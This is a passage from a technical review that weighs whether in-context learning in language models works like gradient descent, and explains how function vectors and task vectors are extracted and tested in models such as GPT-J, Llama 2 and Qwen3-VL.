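*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar et al., 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found flaws in two of the measures. To compare changes in attention output, Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the output without demonstrations, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output without demonstrations is (1, 0, 0), prompting adds (0, 1.73, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). The two changes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Scaling the new outputs to length one turns them into (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting (1, 0, 0) then gives both changes a first entry of −0.5, which raises their cosine to 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

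The problem with the measure of attention scores was that it compared the scores themselves instead of the changes in them. Two models that have barely moved from the same starting point will have similar scores, even if they moved in opposite directions. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes, the average cosine fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

Their more damaging objection concerns the baseline. Random vectors are easy to beat, since two updates that the same network computes from the same text may have much in common even if the network has learned nothing. So they ran the comparison on a network with random weights, and on one that kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers. Averaging their figures over the five datasets for which they report this test gives:

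| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

An untrained network can't do ICL, so a learned form of gradient descent can't explain its similarity scores. Training did not increase the similarity of attention outputs, which affect the prediction more directly than attention scores do. For attention scores, the trained model had the highest similarity on three of the five datasets, with a large lead on SST5 (0.31 against 0.05). Pretraining may therefore create some real resemblance in where the prompted and fine-tuned models attend.

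These results remove most of the support that Dai and colleagues' internal measures gave to the whole-model version, but they do not disprove that version. Deutch and colleagues point out that the measures assume every layer takes its own gradient step in one particular way, so they could miss a looser correspondence. The test also covered only one model.

### Gradients from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection. In a forward pass, a layer's output depends only on the layers before it, a restriction they call layer causality. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights depends on the error at the end of the model and on every layer in between. To match fine-tuning exactly, the fifth layer of a ten-layer model would need information about how layers six to ten will use its output.

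The objection makes the whole-model version implausible but not impossible. Deutch and colleagues cite Panigrahi and colleagues, who show that a transformer can train a smaller transformer inside its forward pass, though Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that actual language models do this. The inner-model version largely avoids the problem because the gradient of a linear regression needs only the inputs, the labels and the current predictions. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, all of these are available at the layer that takes the step.

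To test whether layer causality matters in practice, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning that respects it. They pass the output of each attention layer directly through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, skipping the later layers, to predict the next token. They then update each layer with a gradient step that reduces its own prediction error, without passing gradients back to earlier layers. The predictions from these layers are often reasonably good because the residual stream in the middle of a language model already contains a rough prediction of the next token.

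The modified procedure resembled ICL more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, although both fell on AGNews. These similarities are still low, and the improvement may be due to the modified procedure's much larger gradients, since Deutch and colleagues reused the existing learning rates without tuning them. Its updates also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with those of ordinary fine-tuning, so it is better understood as a different procedure than as an approximation of ordinary fine-tuning.

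### The weights of actual language models

Shen and colleagues ask what the regression results imply for models trained on text. They distinguish two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis is that ICL is equivalent to gradient descent in any pretrained transformer and for any well-defined task. The existence hypothesis is that, for a given task, there are some weights for which the equivalence holds. Constructions such as von Oswald and colleagues' support only the existence hypothesis.

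Shen and colleagues' main evidence that language models don't match the construction is sparsity, the share of a matrix's entries that are zero. The construction's key and query matrices are zero except for a small identity block. At the vector size used in LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so they counted the entries below various small thresholds instead. The shares in LLaMA-7B and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, were far lower than the construction requires.

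This shows that language models don't contain the printed matrices, which few people would expect them to. Whether a matrix has many zeros depends on the coordinates in which it is written. The matrix [1 0; 0 0] keeps the first coordinate of a vector and erases the second. If we rotate the whole model's coordinates by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5], which has no zeros. Training on text does little to favor separate coordinates for inputs and labels. A better test would look for properties that such a rotation doesn't change, such as whether the value matrix computes something like a prediction error.

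Shen and colleagues also object that the construction's factor η/N would have to change with the number of demonstrations and would be infinite when there are none. Linear attention has this problem with prompt length, which softmax attention largely avoids.

Shen and colleagues' last argument about weights uses GPT-J, whose weights kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its few-shot accuracy stayed much the same. They infer that proving an equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent for one setting of the weights is not enough. They are right, but many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so accuracy could stay stable as the weights change whether the model uses gradient descent, function vectors or another mechanism.

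### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues' best-known argument needs no assumption about what the weights look like. It has four steps:

1. If an algorithm is equivalent to ICL, the model it trains must reproduce the prompted model's output for every choice of demonstrations.
2. Reordering the demonstrations must therefore change both outputs by the same amount.
3. Gradient descent on the whole set of demonstrations uses their average gradient, which is the same in any order.
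4. The output of a prompted language model does change with the order.

ICL in these models is therefore not exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues apply the argument to the inner-model version too, because averaging over the examples removes the effect of their order, whichever weights the gradient updates.

The fourth step is an empirical claim, which was tested on AGNews with LLaMA-7B. The test put eight demonstrations in ten different orders and added up how much each vocabulary token's probability varied across the orders. The variation was much greater for prompting than for fine-tuning. The same was true of GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

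The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the words "exactly" and "full-batch". Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent is sensitive to order when it processes the demonstrations one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues' construction also processes one demonstration at a time. Even von Oswald and colleagues' layers no longer implement full-batch gradient descent when a causal mask prevents earlier demonstrations from attending to later ones.

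Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and also measured stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, and Adam, a common variant with adaptive step sizes. Prompting was still much more sensitive to order than either. But they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the demonstrations), took measurements every 20, and report that sensitivity declined as training went on. A small example shows why it should. Suppose a linear model starts at zero and trains with a learning rate of 0.5 on two demonstrations, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), both labeled 1.

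| | Weights after one pass | Prediction for the query (0, 1) | Prediction after many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) comes first | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) comes first | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

After one pass over the demonstrations, their order changes the prediction by a factor of two. After many passes, both orders arrive at the weights (1, 0), which fit both demonstrations exactly, and the difference disappears. If a forward pass carries out a few sequential gradient steps, the relevant comparison is with the first pass over the demonstrations, which Shen and colleagues did not measure. Their results count against full-batch gradient descent and against training to convergence in any order, but they do not rule out a few sequential steps.

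### Eight demonstrations and 200 epochs

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE, another dataset about whether one statement follows from another. They then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 epochs at four learning rates, computing the error only on the labels. In one condition they updated the whole model. In two others they updated only a single layer's value matrix, as a stand-in for the inner model. They chose that layer at random, from the last four layers in one condition and from the middle of the model in the other.

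The comparison covered accuracy and each model's ten most probable tokens. If the two lists have six tokens in common, the token overlap is 0.6. Another measure weights the shared tokens by their probabilities. The two token measures can reveal differences that accuracy misses, since two models may both rank "Sports" first but have entirely different tokens below it.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three measures, whichever weights Shen and colleagues updated. Prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster as they added demonstrations. The token overlap between prompting and fine-tuning was lower than the overlap between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. With one demonstration, some version of fine-tuning had nearly the same accuracy as prompting on every dataset, but the closest version varied between datasets, and the token lists still differed.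 The gap was similar in GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA-7B.

Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned checkpoints from different learning rates and epochs. By this standard, one run of gradient descent isn't equivalent to another. Low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore shows only that prompting doesn't match the particular runs they tried, not that it works by something other than gradient descent.

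Fine-tuning did much better with more data:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 demonstrations | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| RTE | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| AGNews | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning with 512 demonstrations reached accuracies comparable to prompting with far fewer. The CB figure is uncertain because Deutch and colleagues count only 250 training examples in that dataset. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model recognises the task from the demonstrations and uses what it learned about it in pretraining, while a fine-tuned model overfits. This explanation is close to the function-vector account and would explain why a prompt needs only a few examples.

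However, training for 200 epochs on eight examples is very likely to overfit. Shen and colleagues chose that number to ensure convergence, but a forward pass doesn't train to convergence on the language model's own loss in any version of the implicit gradient descent account. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, one layer corresponds to one gradient step, and the loss is the squared error of a small regression.

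The single-layer conditions don't solve this problem. In the construction, the value matrix stays fixed during a forward pass, so fine-tuning it to improve the model's final answer is a different operation from the implicit gradient step and uses a different loss. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible subsets of weights and did not identify an inner model. They also grant that the universal hypothesis may be too strong, and that a more reasonable one might hold only for certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations. Their experiment is good evidence against treating prompting as interchangeable with ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether some layers of LLaMA-7B take gradient steps on an unidentified inner model.

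### What each method generalises to

More recent experiments give a model the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and compare what it can do with that information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) uses the term ICL broadly, since most of its prompts contain documents full of invented facts instead of input-output pairs. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about few-shot prompting.

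The first experiment tested the "reversal curse", the finding by Berglund and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The training data described fictional celebrities, such as the statement that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description, and the model had to choose the right name from four options. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly almost every time when the whole dataset was in its prompt. When it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead, its accuracy was near zero.

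Accuracy near zero is worse than the 25% that guessing would give. This happened because the dataset also contained celebrities whose descriptions came before their names in some examples, and the fine-tuned model always gave more probability to names it had seen after a description, whatever the description was. Fine-tuning had made particular names more likely as answers without linking them to the facts in both directions.

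The advantage of prompting varied with the material:

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 comparisons between nonsense entities, tested in reverse | Prompting better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Prompting much better; fine-tuning above chance |
| A hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, tested on reversals and syllogisms | Prompting better; fine-tuning above chance on reversals |
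| The same hierarchy, tested on categories for which training gave a single fact | Both poor, with minimal benefit from prompting |

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models can get some reversals in the hierarchy right because other facts support the same conclusion. If a model has learned that eagles have wings, it can reach "eagles are a type of bird" by association, even if the relation appeared in training only as "birds include eagles". In a preliminary experiment closer to few-shot learning, they asked the model to apply an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples.

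The researchers also closed the gap by having a model read the training documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data often did better than prompting. Gradient descent could therefore learn the reversed facts once they were stated in the training data, but it did not produce them from the original sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the whole-model version, because a prompt that acted like fine-tuning on its contents should fail on the same reversals. The main weaknesses of the evidence are that it comes from a single model and that the nonsense words may have interfered with that model's reasoning.

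Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking on a different kind of task. They taught 18 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, artificial languages that could not have appeared in the pretraining data. A grammar generates each string by replacing symbols step by step. For instance, one symbol becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. The models received example strings without instructions, either in a prompt or as training data for up to 50 epochs.

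To compare the two methods fairly, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model assigns higher probability to a valid string than to an invalid one that differs by a single edit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings (for example, 512), every model scored above 0.99. With prompts of up to 32 strings, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, although prompting came close in three of them. On languages with altered rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language nearest to the original.

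The two studies are compatible. In most of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the answer follows from stated facts by reasoning the model could already do. The artificial languages require the model to learn a new statistical pattern, which many passes of gradient descent are well suited to do. Each result is still evidence against the whole-model version, since two equivalent procedures should succeed and fail on the same tasks. That evidence would be stronger if either study had used a single pass of fine-tuning, as Dai and colleagues did.

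Ghosh and colleagues also correlated the errors the two methods made on the same strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the methods learn similarly at first and diverge as they get better. But the early agreement may arise only because, with very few examples, neither method has moved far from the pretrained model's predictions about which strings are likely. The later divergence is more informative because it appears when each method has learned something.

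Prompting was also much more sensitive to the symbols used. With the same grammar, it did worst when the language consisted of tokens that are rare in pretraining data, while fine-tuning was fairly robust. Fine-tuning can adjust how a model represents an unfamiliar token, but a prompt can only use the representations learned in pretraining. An inner model would have the same limitation because it also learns on top of fixed features. This difference is therefore evidence against the whole-model version but is compatible with the inner-model version.

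### Two tasks in one prompt

Examples in a prompt can also conflict with one another. *When Context Sticks* describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B, a chat model, answered questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when each prompt contained one story, but only about 75% correctly when a prompt contained eight. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but removing the oldest ones kept performance stable.

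*When Context Sticks* studies such interference under more controlled conditions, in small transformers trained on regression. Each prompt gives up to 20 examples of a linear function of two inputs, then up to 20 examples of a quadratic one, and the model must predict the quadratic function's value for a new input. More linear examples made the prediction worse, and more quadratic examples improved it, with diminishing returns. With no linear examples, the error was almost zero after more than two quadratic ones. Switching from quadratic to linear examples gave the same general pattern.

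How quickly a model recovered depended on its training. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the query was quadratic, but they had become worse at linear functions. Models trained on the two in random order recovered least. No training sequence contained a switch, so training put no pressure on the models to learn that earlier examples might stop being relevant.

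This interference is consistent with implicit gradient descent. A single inner model fitted to all the examples in the prompt would also produce a compromise between the linear and quadratic functions, as would a Bayesian average over tasks. To separate the effect of order from the effect of mixing, an experiment would need to present the same examples in both orders with the same query. Full-batch gradient descent would then give the same answer both times, while sequential gradient descent would generally give different answers. In *When Context Sticks*, the query always comes from the later task, so reversing the order also changes which task is tested.

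## How a function vector is extracted and what it does

The function-vector account began with an experiment on GPT-J, a model pretrained on text. Todd and colleagues gave it many few-shot prompts for the antonym task and averaged the residual stream at the last token, after layer 12. When they added this average at the same point in prompts that contained a new word and no demonstrations, the model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contains some information about the task, but it also contains everything else the layers have written, so the next step was to isolate the part that produces the effect.

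### Choosing the heads

Only attention heads can bring information from the demonstrations to the last position, so Todd and colleagues searched among the heads. GPT-J has 448 of them, 16 in each of 28 layers. For the antonym task, the procedure is:

1. Collect 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each, keeping only prompts for which the model ranks the right answer first.
2. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
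3. Make 25 shuffled prompts, which pair each input with a random answer ("hot → short, tall → cold, early →").
4. Run a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last token with its antonym average, and measure how much the probability of "late" rises.
5. Repeat this for every head, shuffled prompt and task, and average the rises for each head.
6. Keep the heads with the largest averages, and add up their antonym outputs from step 2.

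In symbols, let aₗⱼ(p) be the output of head j in layer ℓ on prompt p. Its average over the set Pₜ of correct prompts for task t is

āₗⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p)

For a shuffled prompt p̃ with right answer y, the head's causal indirect effect is

CIE = P(y | p̃, with aₗⱼ replaced by āₗⱼ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability of "late" is 0.10 after a shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the effect is 0.06. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these differences over all shuffled prompts and tasks. If A is the set of heads with the highest AIE, the function vector is

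vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ(t), summed over the heads in A

A head's output on one prompt depends partly on the words in that prompt. Averaging the output over 100 antonym prompts with different words cancels much of this variation and leaves what the prompts have in common. What remains includes features that prompts for other tasks share, such as the question-and-answer layout.

For GPT-J, the AIE is averaged over 18 tasks, so every task's function vector uses the same heads, and only their average outputs differ. The largest AIE is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Meta's Llama 2 70B, so no single head comes close to restoring the tasks by itself. The top ten heads in GPT-J lie mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the demonstrated answers, such as "cold" and "short". Three of them also score highly as induction heads on repeated random tokens. The AIE measures what a head can restore,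 but testing whether few-shot accuracy depends on that head requires ablation.

Researchers choose the number of heads by judgement. Todd and colleagues used ten in GPT-J because the benefit of adding more began to level off at that number for most tasks. They used 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, so they used about 2% of the heads in each model. Later, *AlgoTrace* (2025) used 20 heads in Llama-3-8B and 35 in Phi-4, while *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 even in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The location of the heads varies too. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) studied tasks about negation and measured effects on prompts without demonstrations instead of shuffled prompts. It found the strongest heads in the middle to late layers of GPT-J and Qwen3-4B.

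Choosing attention heads by the size of their output is unreliable because some heads have large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tried this method in Gemma-2-2B, and the resulting vector had no success at any strength on the task of naming capitals. Subtracting each head's average output over a general corpus before ranking removes much of this problem, so useful heads can be found without a causal test.

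### Adding the vector to a new prompt

The function vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so a researcher can add it at the last token of any prompt. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues usually did this after layer 9:

h₉′ = h₉ + vₜ

In Llama 2 70B they used layer 26 of 80, again about a third of the way up. They then checked whether the most probable next token was the first token of the right answer.

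The function vector is the sum of average outputs from attention heads in different layers, including one in layer 24, but the whole sum is added at layer 9. This differs from a normal forward pass. In a variant closer to a normal pass, Todd and colleagues added each head's average output at its own layer, and the best accuracy was about the same on most tasks.

The main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion weights.

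| Model | Accuracy with shuffled demonstrations (%) | Accuracy without demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J with the average residual stream added | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J with the function vector added | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-NeoX with the function vector added | 90.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector added | 96.5 | 83.8 |

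These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% is the share of GPT-J's correct ten-demonstration answers that the vector recovers. Todd and colleagues also ran GPT-J on all queries and found similar results, with small drops on a few tasks.

The column without demonstrations is the harder test. A shuffled prompt for capital cities still contains capital cities as answers, and the model can sometimes infer the task from them. Without demonstrations, the vector has to supply this information too. The average residual stream does well in the shuffled column but adds only four points in the column without demonstrations.

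On 34 further tasks, average accuracy without demonstrations reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, however, the vector had little effect on finding synonyms, judging sentiment, naming an athlete's sport or putting a first letter in lower case. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked in Qwen3 models, but the same approach had not yet induced tasks without demonstrations in Gemma 3.

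Todd and colleagues also added the vectors to ordinary sentences, at the end of the prompt and at every token the model then generated. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. The vector could also override the meaning of the sentence. When prompted for a synonym of "erroneous", GPT-J with the vector added gave "correct", and across many words this prompt produced antonyms 52.7% of the time.

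The prompt's wording greatly affected accuracy on some tasks. With the English–French vector, GPT-J translated correctly in 51.2% of cases after "The word 'x', means", but in only 19.0% after "When I think of x, I usually". The vector also sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than the demonstrated task. A simpler explanation may be that the intervention was repeated at every new token, pushing GPT-J towards French each time.

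### A trigger or a list of likely words

Alternatively, the vector might only make typical answers more likely, for example by raising the probability of "Paris" and "London" in the capital-city task whatever the query is. Decoding the vectors gives this some support. Todd and colleagues passed each vector through the model's final output step, as if it were the residual stream after the last layer, and looked at the most probable tokens. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector gave plural nouns. The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the English–French vector gave nonsense.

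To test whether these words are enough, they built new vectors that decode to the same words. Let D(v) be the probability distribution that a vector v decodes to, and let Qₖ be the original vector's distribution restricted to its k most probable tokens. They searched for the vector

v̂ₖ = argmin over v of CE(Qₖ, D(v))

where CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The match was nearly perfect for every task, but the new vectors usually worked much less well. Accuracy in GPT-J without demonstrations was:

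| Task | Function vector (%) | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens (%) | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital cities | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Promoting the right kind of word seems to be a large part of the effect for capital cities, but the top 100 words are almost useless for antonyms and translation. The better results in the last column don't support the word-list explanation, because GPT-J's residual stream has only 4,096 entries. Matching 50,000 probabilities leaves little freedom in the choice of vector, so the search may have recovered something close to the original.

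The changes in the model's output are more direct evidence. With the query "South Africa", the capital-city vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, making it about 110 times as likely. The log probability of "London", one of the vector's own decoded words, rose by only 1.3. With the query "static", the antonym vector raised the log probabilities of "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" by 3.7 to 4.0, but that of "counterpart" by only 0.4. If the vector only promoted a fixed list of words, it would promote the same words for every query, so later layers must combine the vector with the query.

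A single function vector produces antonyms in both directions, so it cannot work as a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. If adding v to the vector for "hot" gave "cold", and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then 2v would be zero and v would do nothing. Todd and colleagues found similar behaviour with longer cycles, where a single "next item" vector led GPT-J from "Sunday" to "Monday", from "December" to "January" and from "z" to "a".

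The effect also depends on the layer at which the vector is added. On tasks like antonyms, it falls to almost nothing in late layers, after about layer 48 in Llama 2 70B. A vector added to the residual stream reaches the output both directly and through the remaining layers. If the direct route caused the effect, adding the vector late should work as well as adding it early, so the early vector must act through computations in the layers that follow. The pattern is weaker for tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as picking an item from a list, where GPT-J's accuracy changed little with the layer.

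More recent models give similar results with a different kind of vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made each vector by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without demonstrations from the average on few-shot prompts. The vectors were tested on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the model's output step could almost never decode the right answer from any layer before the intervention. That is less surprising, because the answer need not be present before the vector triggers the task. Nadaf's prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector had less information to supply.

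### Splitting the forward pass in two

Hendel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently, without searching for heads. They ask whether ICL separates into a learning stage, which turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and an application stage, which uses θ to answer the query x:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

T is the whole transformer, A is the learning stage, and f is the application stage. It isn't obvious that T separates into these two stages, because attention lets every layer use both the demonstrations and the query.

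Hendel and colleagues compute the vector with a dummy query. For antonyms, the prompt could be "hot → cold, tall → short, plum →". They save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L as the task vector θ. They then run the model on "early →" alone and replace the arrow's residual stream after layer L with θ. The vector can't contain the answer to "early" because the model computed it without seeing that word. The later layers can't attend to the demonstrations because those are no longer in the prompt.

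They tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, and chose L by accuracy on separate data. The best L was at a similar intermediate depth in all of them. The procedure kept around 80 to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while the models reached only 10 to 20% of it with neither demonstrations nor a task vector. Some results for LLaMA 13B are:

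| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Ordinary few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

This experiment shows that a vector computed without the real query can be enough. But in a normal forward pass, the later layers could still rely on the demonstrations. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector of another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, a LLaMA model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations showed picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked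 the first in 78% of cases. The later layers mostly follow the vector, at least when the vector is this strong.

The split also rules out some explanations of ICL on these tasks. Nearest-neighbour methods and softmax attention used as kernel smoothing both have to compare the query with each demonstration, so they can't finish learning before they receive the query. A linear inner model trained by gradient descent can, because its weights don't depend on the query. The result therefore favours a compact summary of the demonstrations over a fresh comparison for each query.

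Task vectors are fairly stable. Hendel and colleagues made 50 for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. Decoding the vectors into tokens gave less consistent results across models. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", though neither word was in the prompt. In GPT-J and Pythia 12B, the top tokens for the same task were mostly common words and fragments.

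The two methods differ in several ways that affect how their results compare:

| | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Average outputs of selected heads | The whole residual stream at one position and layer |
| Where it comes from | 100 prompts | One prompt with a dummy query |
| How it enters the new prompt | Added to the residual stream | Replaces the residual stream |
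| Which queries count | Mainly those the model gets right with ten demonstrations | All test queries |

Because of these differences, Hendel and colleagues' higher recovery doesn't show that a whole hidden state represents the task better than a function vector does. The 9.5% that Todd and colleagues report for an average residual stream doesn't refute task vectors either, because they added the average to the existing state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state. The function vector's advantage is that it narrows the source of the task representation down to a few heads, which researchers can then examine or remove.

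### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector represents a task, combining vectors might combine tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and then calculated a vector for giving the capital of the last:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

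This works if each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation. Subtracting First-Copy then removes "first" and "copy" and leaves "last" and "capital". They compared the calculated vector with one extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, this time counting all queries:

| Task applied to the last item | GPT-J: few-shot | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: calculated | Llama 2 70B: few-shot | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: calculated |
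|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Capitalisation | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In GPT-J, the calculated vector for capitals did better than both the extracted vector and ten demonstrations. But the calculated vectors for antonyms and French failed, and the one for plurals fell far short of the few-shot prompt. In Llama 2 70B, the calculated vector scored within 0.04 of the extracted one on all six tasks in the table, and where it failed, as with French, the extracted vector failed too. The arithmetic therefore seems sound in that model, and the weakness is in how well any single function vector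 can trigger the combined task. In Llama 2 13B, however, the calculated vector for capitals scored only 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the extracted one.

All of these combinations pair a choice of word with an operation on it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the two may rely on complementary mechanisms, which would make them easier to combine than two operations in a row. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) tested two operations in a row, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into French. Adding the vectors for the two steps came reasonably close to the performance of a new vector trained on the combined task. However, the researchers had also trained the vectors for the individual steps, so the result shows that the model can respond to such vectors but not that it produces them when it processes demonstrations.

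### Visual relations

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applies the procedure to two models that take images as well as text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each demonstration pairs an image with the names of two objects in it, such as a cup and the lamp above it. The model has to infer the relation, then name the object that has the same relation to a given object in a new image. For the synthetic images, the corrupted prompts mix four relations (above, below, left of and right of) instead of shuffling the answers. The researchers again kept the ten heads with the highest AIE, but chose them separately for each relation.

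The extracted vectors helped, though both models were poor at the task to begin with. On images of objects that had not appeared in the extraction data, results were:

| Model | Four demonstrations (%) | Extracted vector (%) | Vector after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3 | 23.3 | 72.2 |

For the last column, the researchers used gradient descent to adjust the vectors on 1,000 examples while keeping the model's weights fixed. The jump in Qwen3-VL suggests that the model can handle these relations far better than its few-shot accuracy implies when given the right vector, which four demonstrations evidently don't produce.

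The vectors could also represent relations that had no vector of their own, such as "above left". Given one example, with object x₁ and answer y₁, the method tries each of the four basic vectors and weights it by how probable it makes the answer:

wₜ = P(y₁ | x₁, vₜ) / Σₛ P(y₁ | x₁, vₛ)

where s runs over the four relations. If the "above" and "left of" vectors make the answer equally probable and the other two give it no probability, each gets a weight of one half. The weighted sum of the vectors then goes into a new image without the example. Accuracy rose from 8.1% with four ordinary demonstrations to 16.8% in OpenFlamingo, and from 28.7% to 45.1% in Qwen3-VL. The model does not choose the weights within a single forward pass, since the researchers calculate them from four separate runs. The result is good evidence that these models can use a blend of task vectors, but weaker evidence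 that they form such blends when they learn from a prompt.

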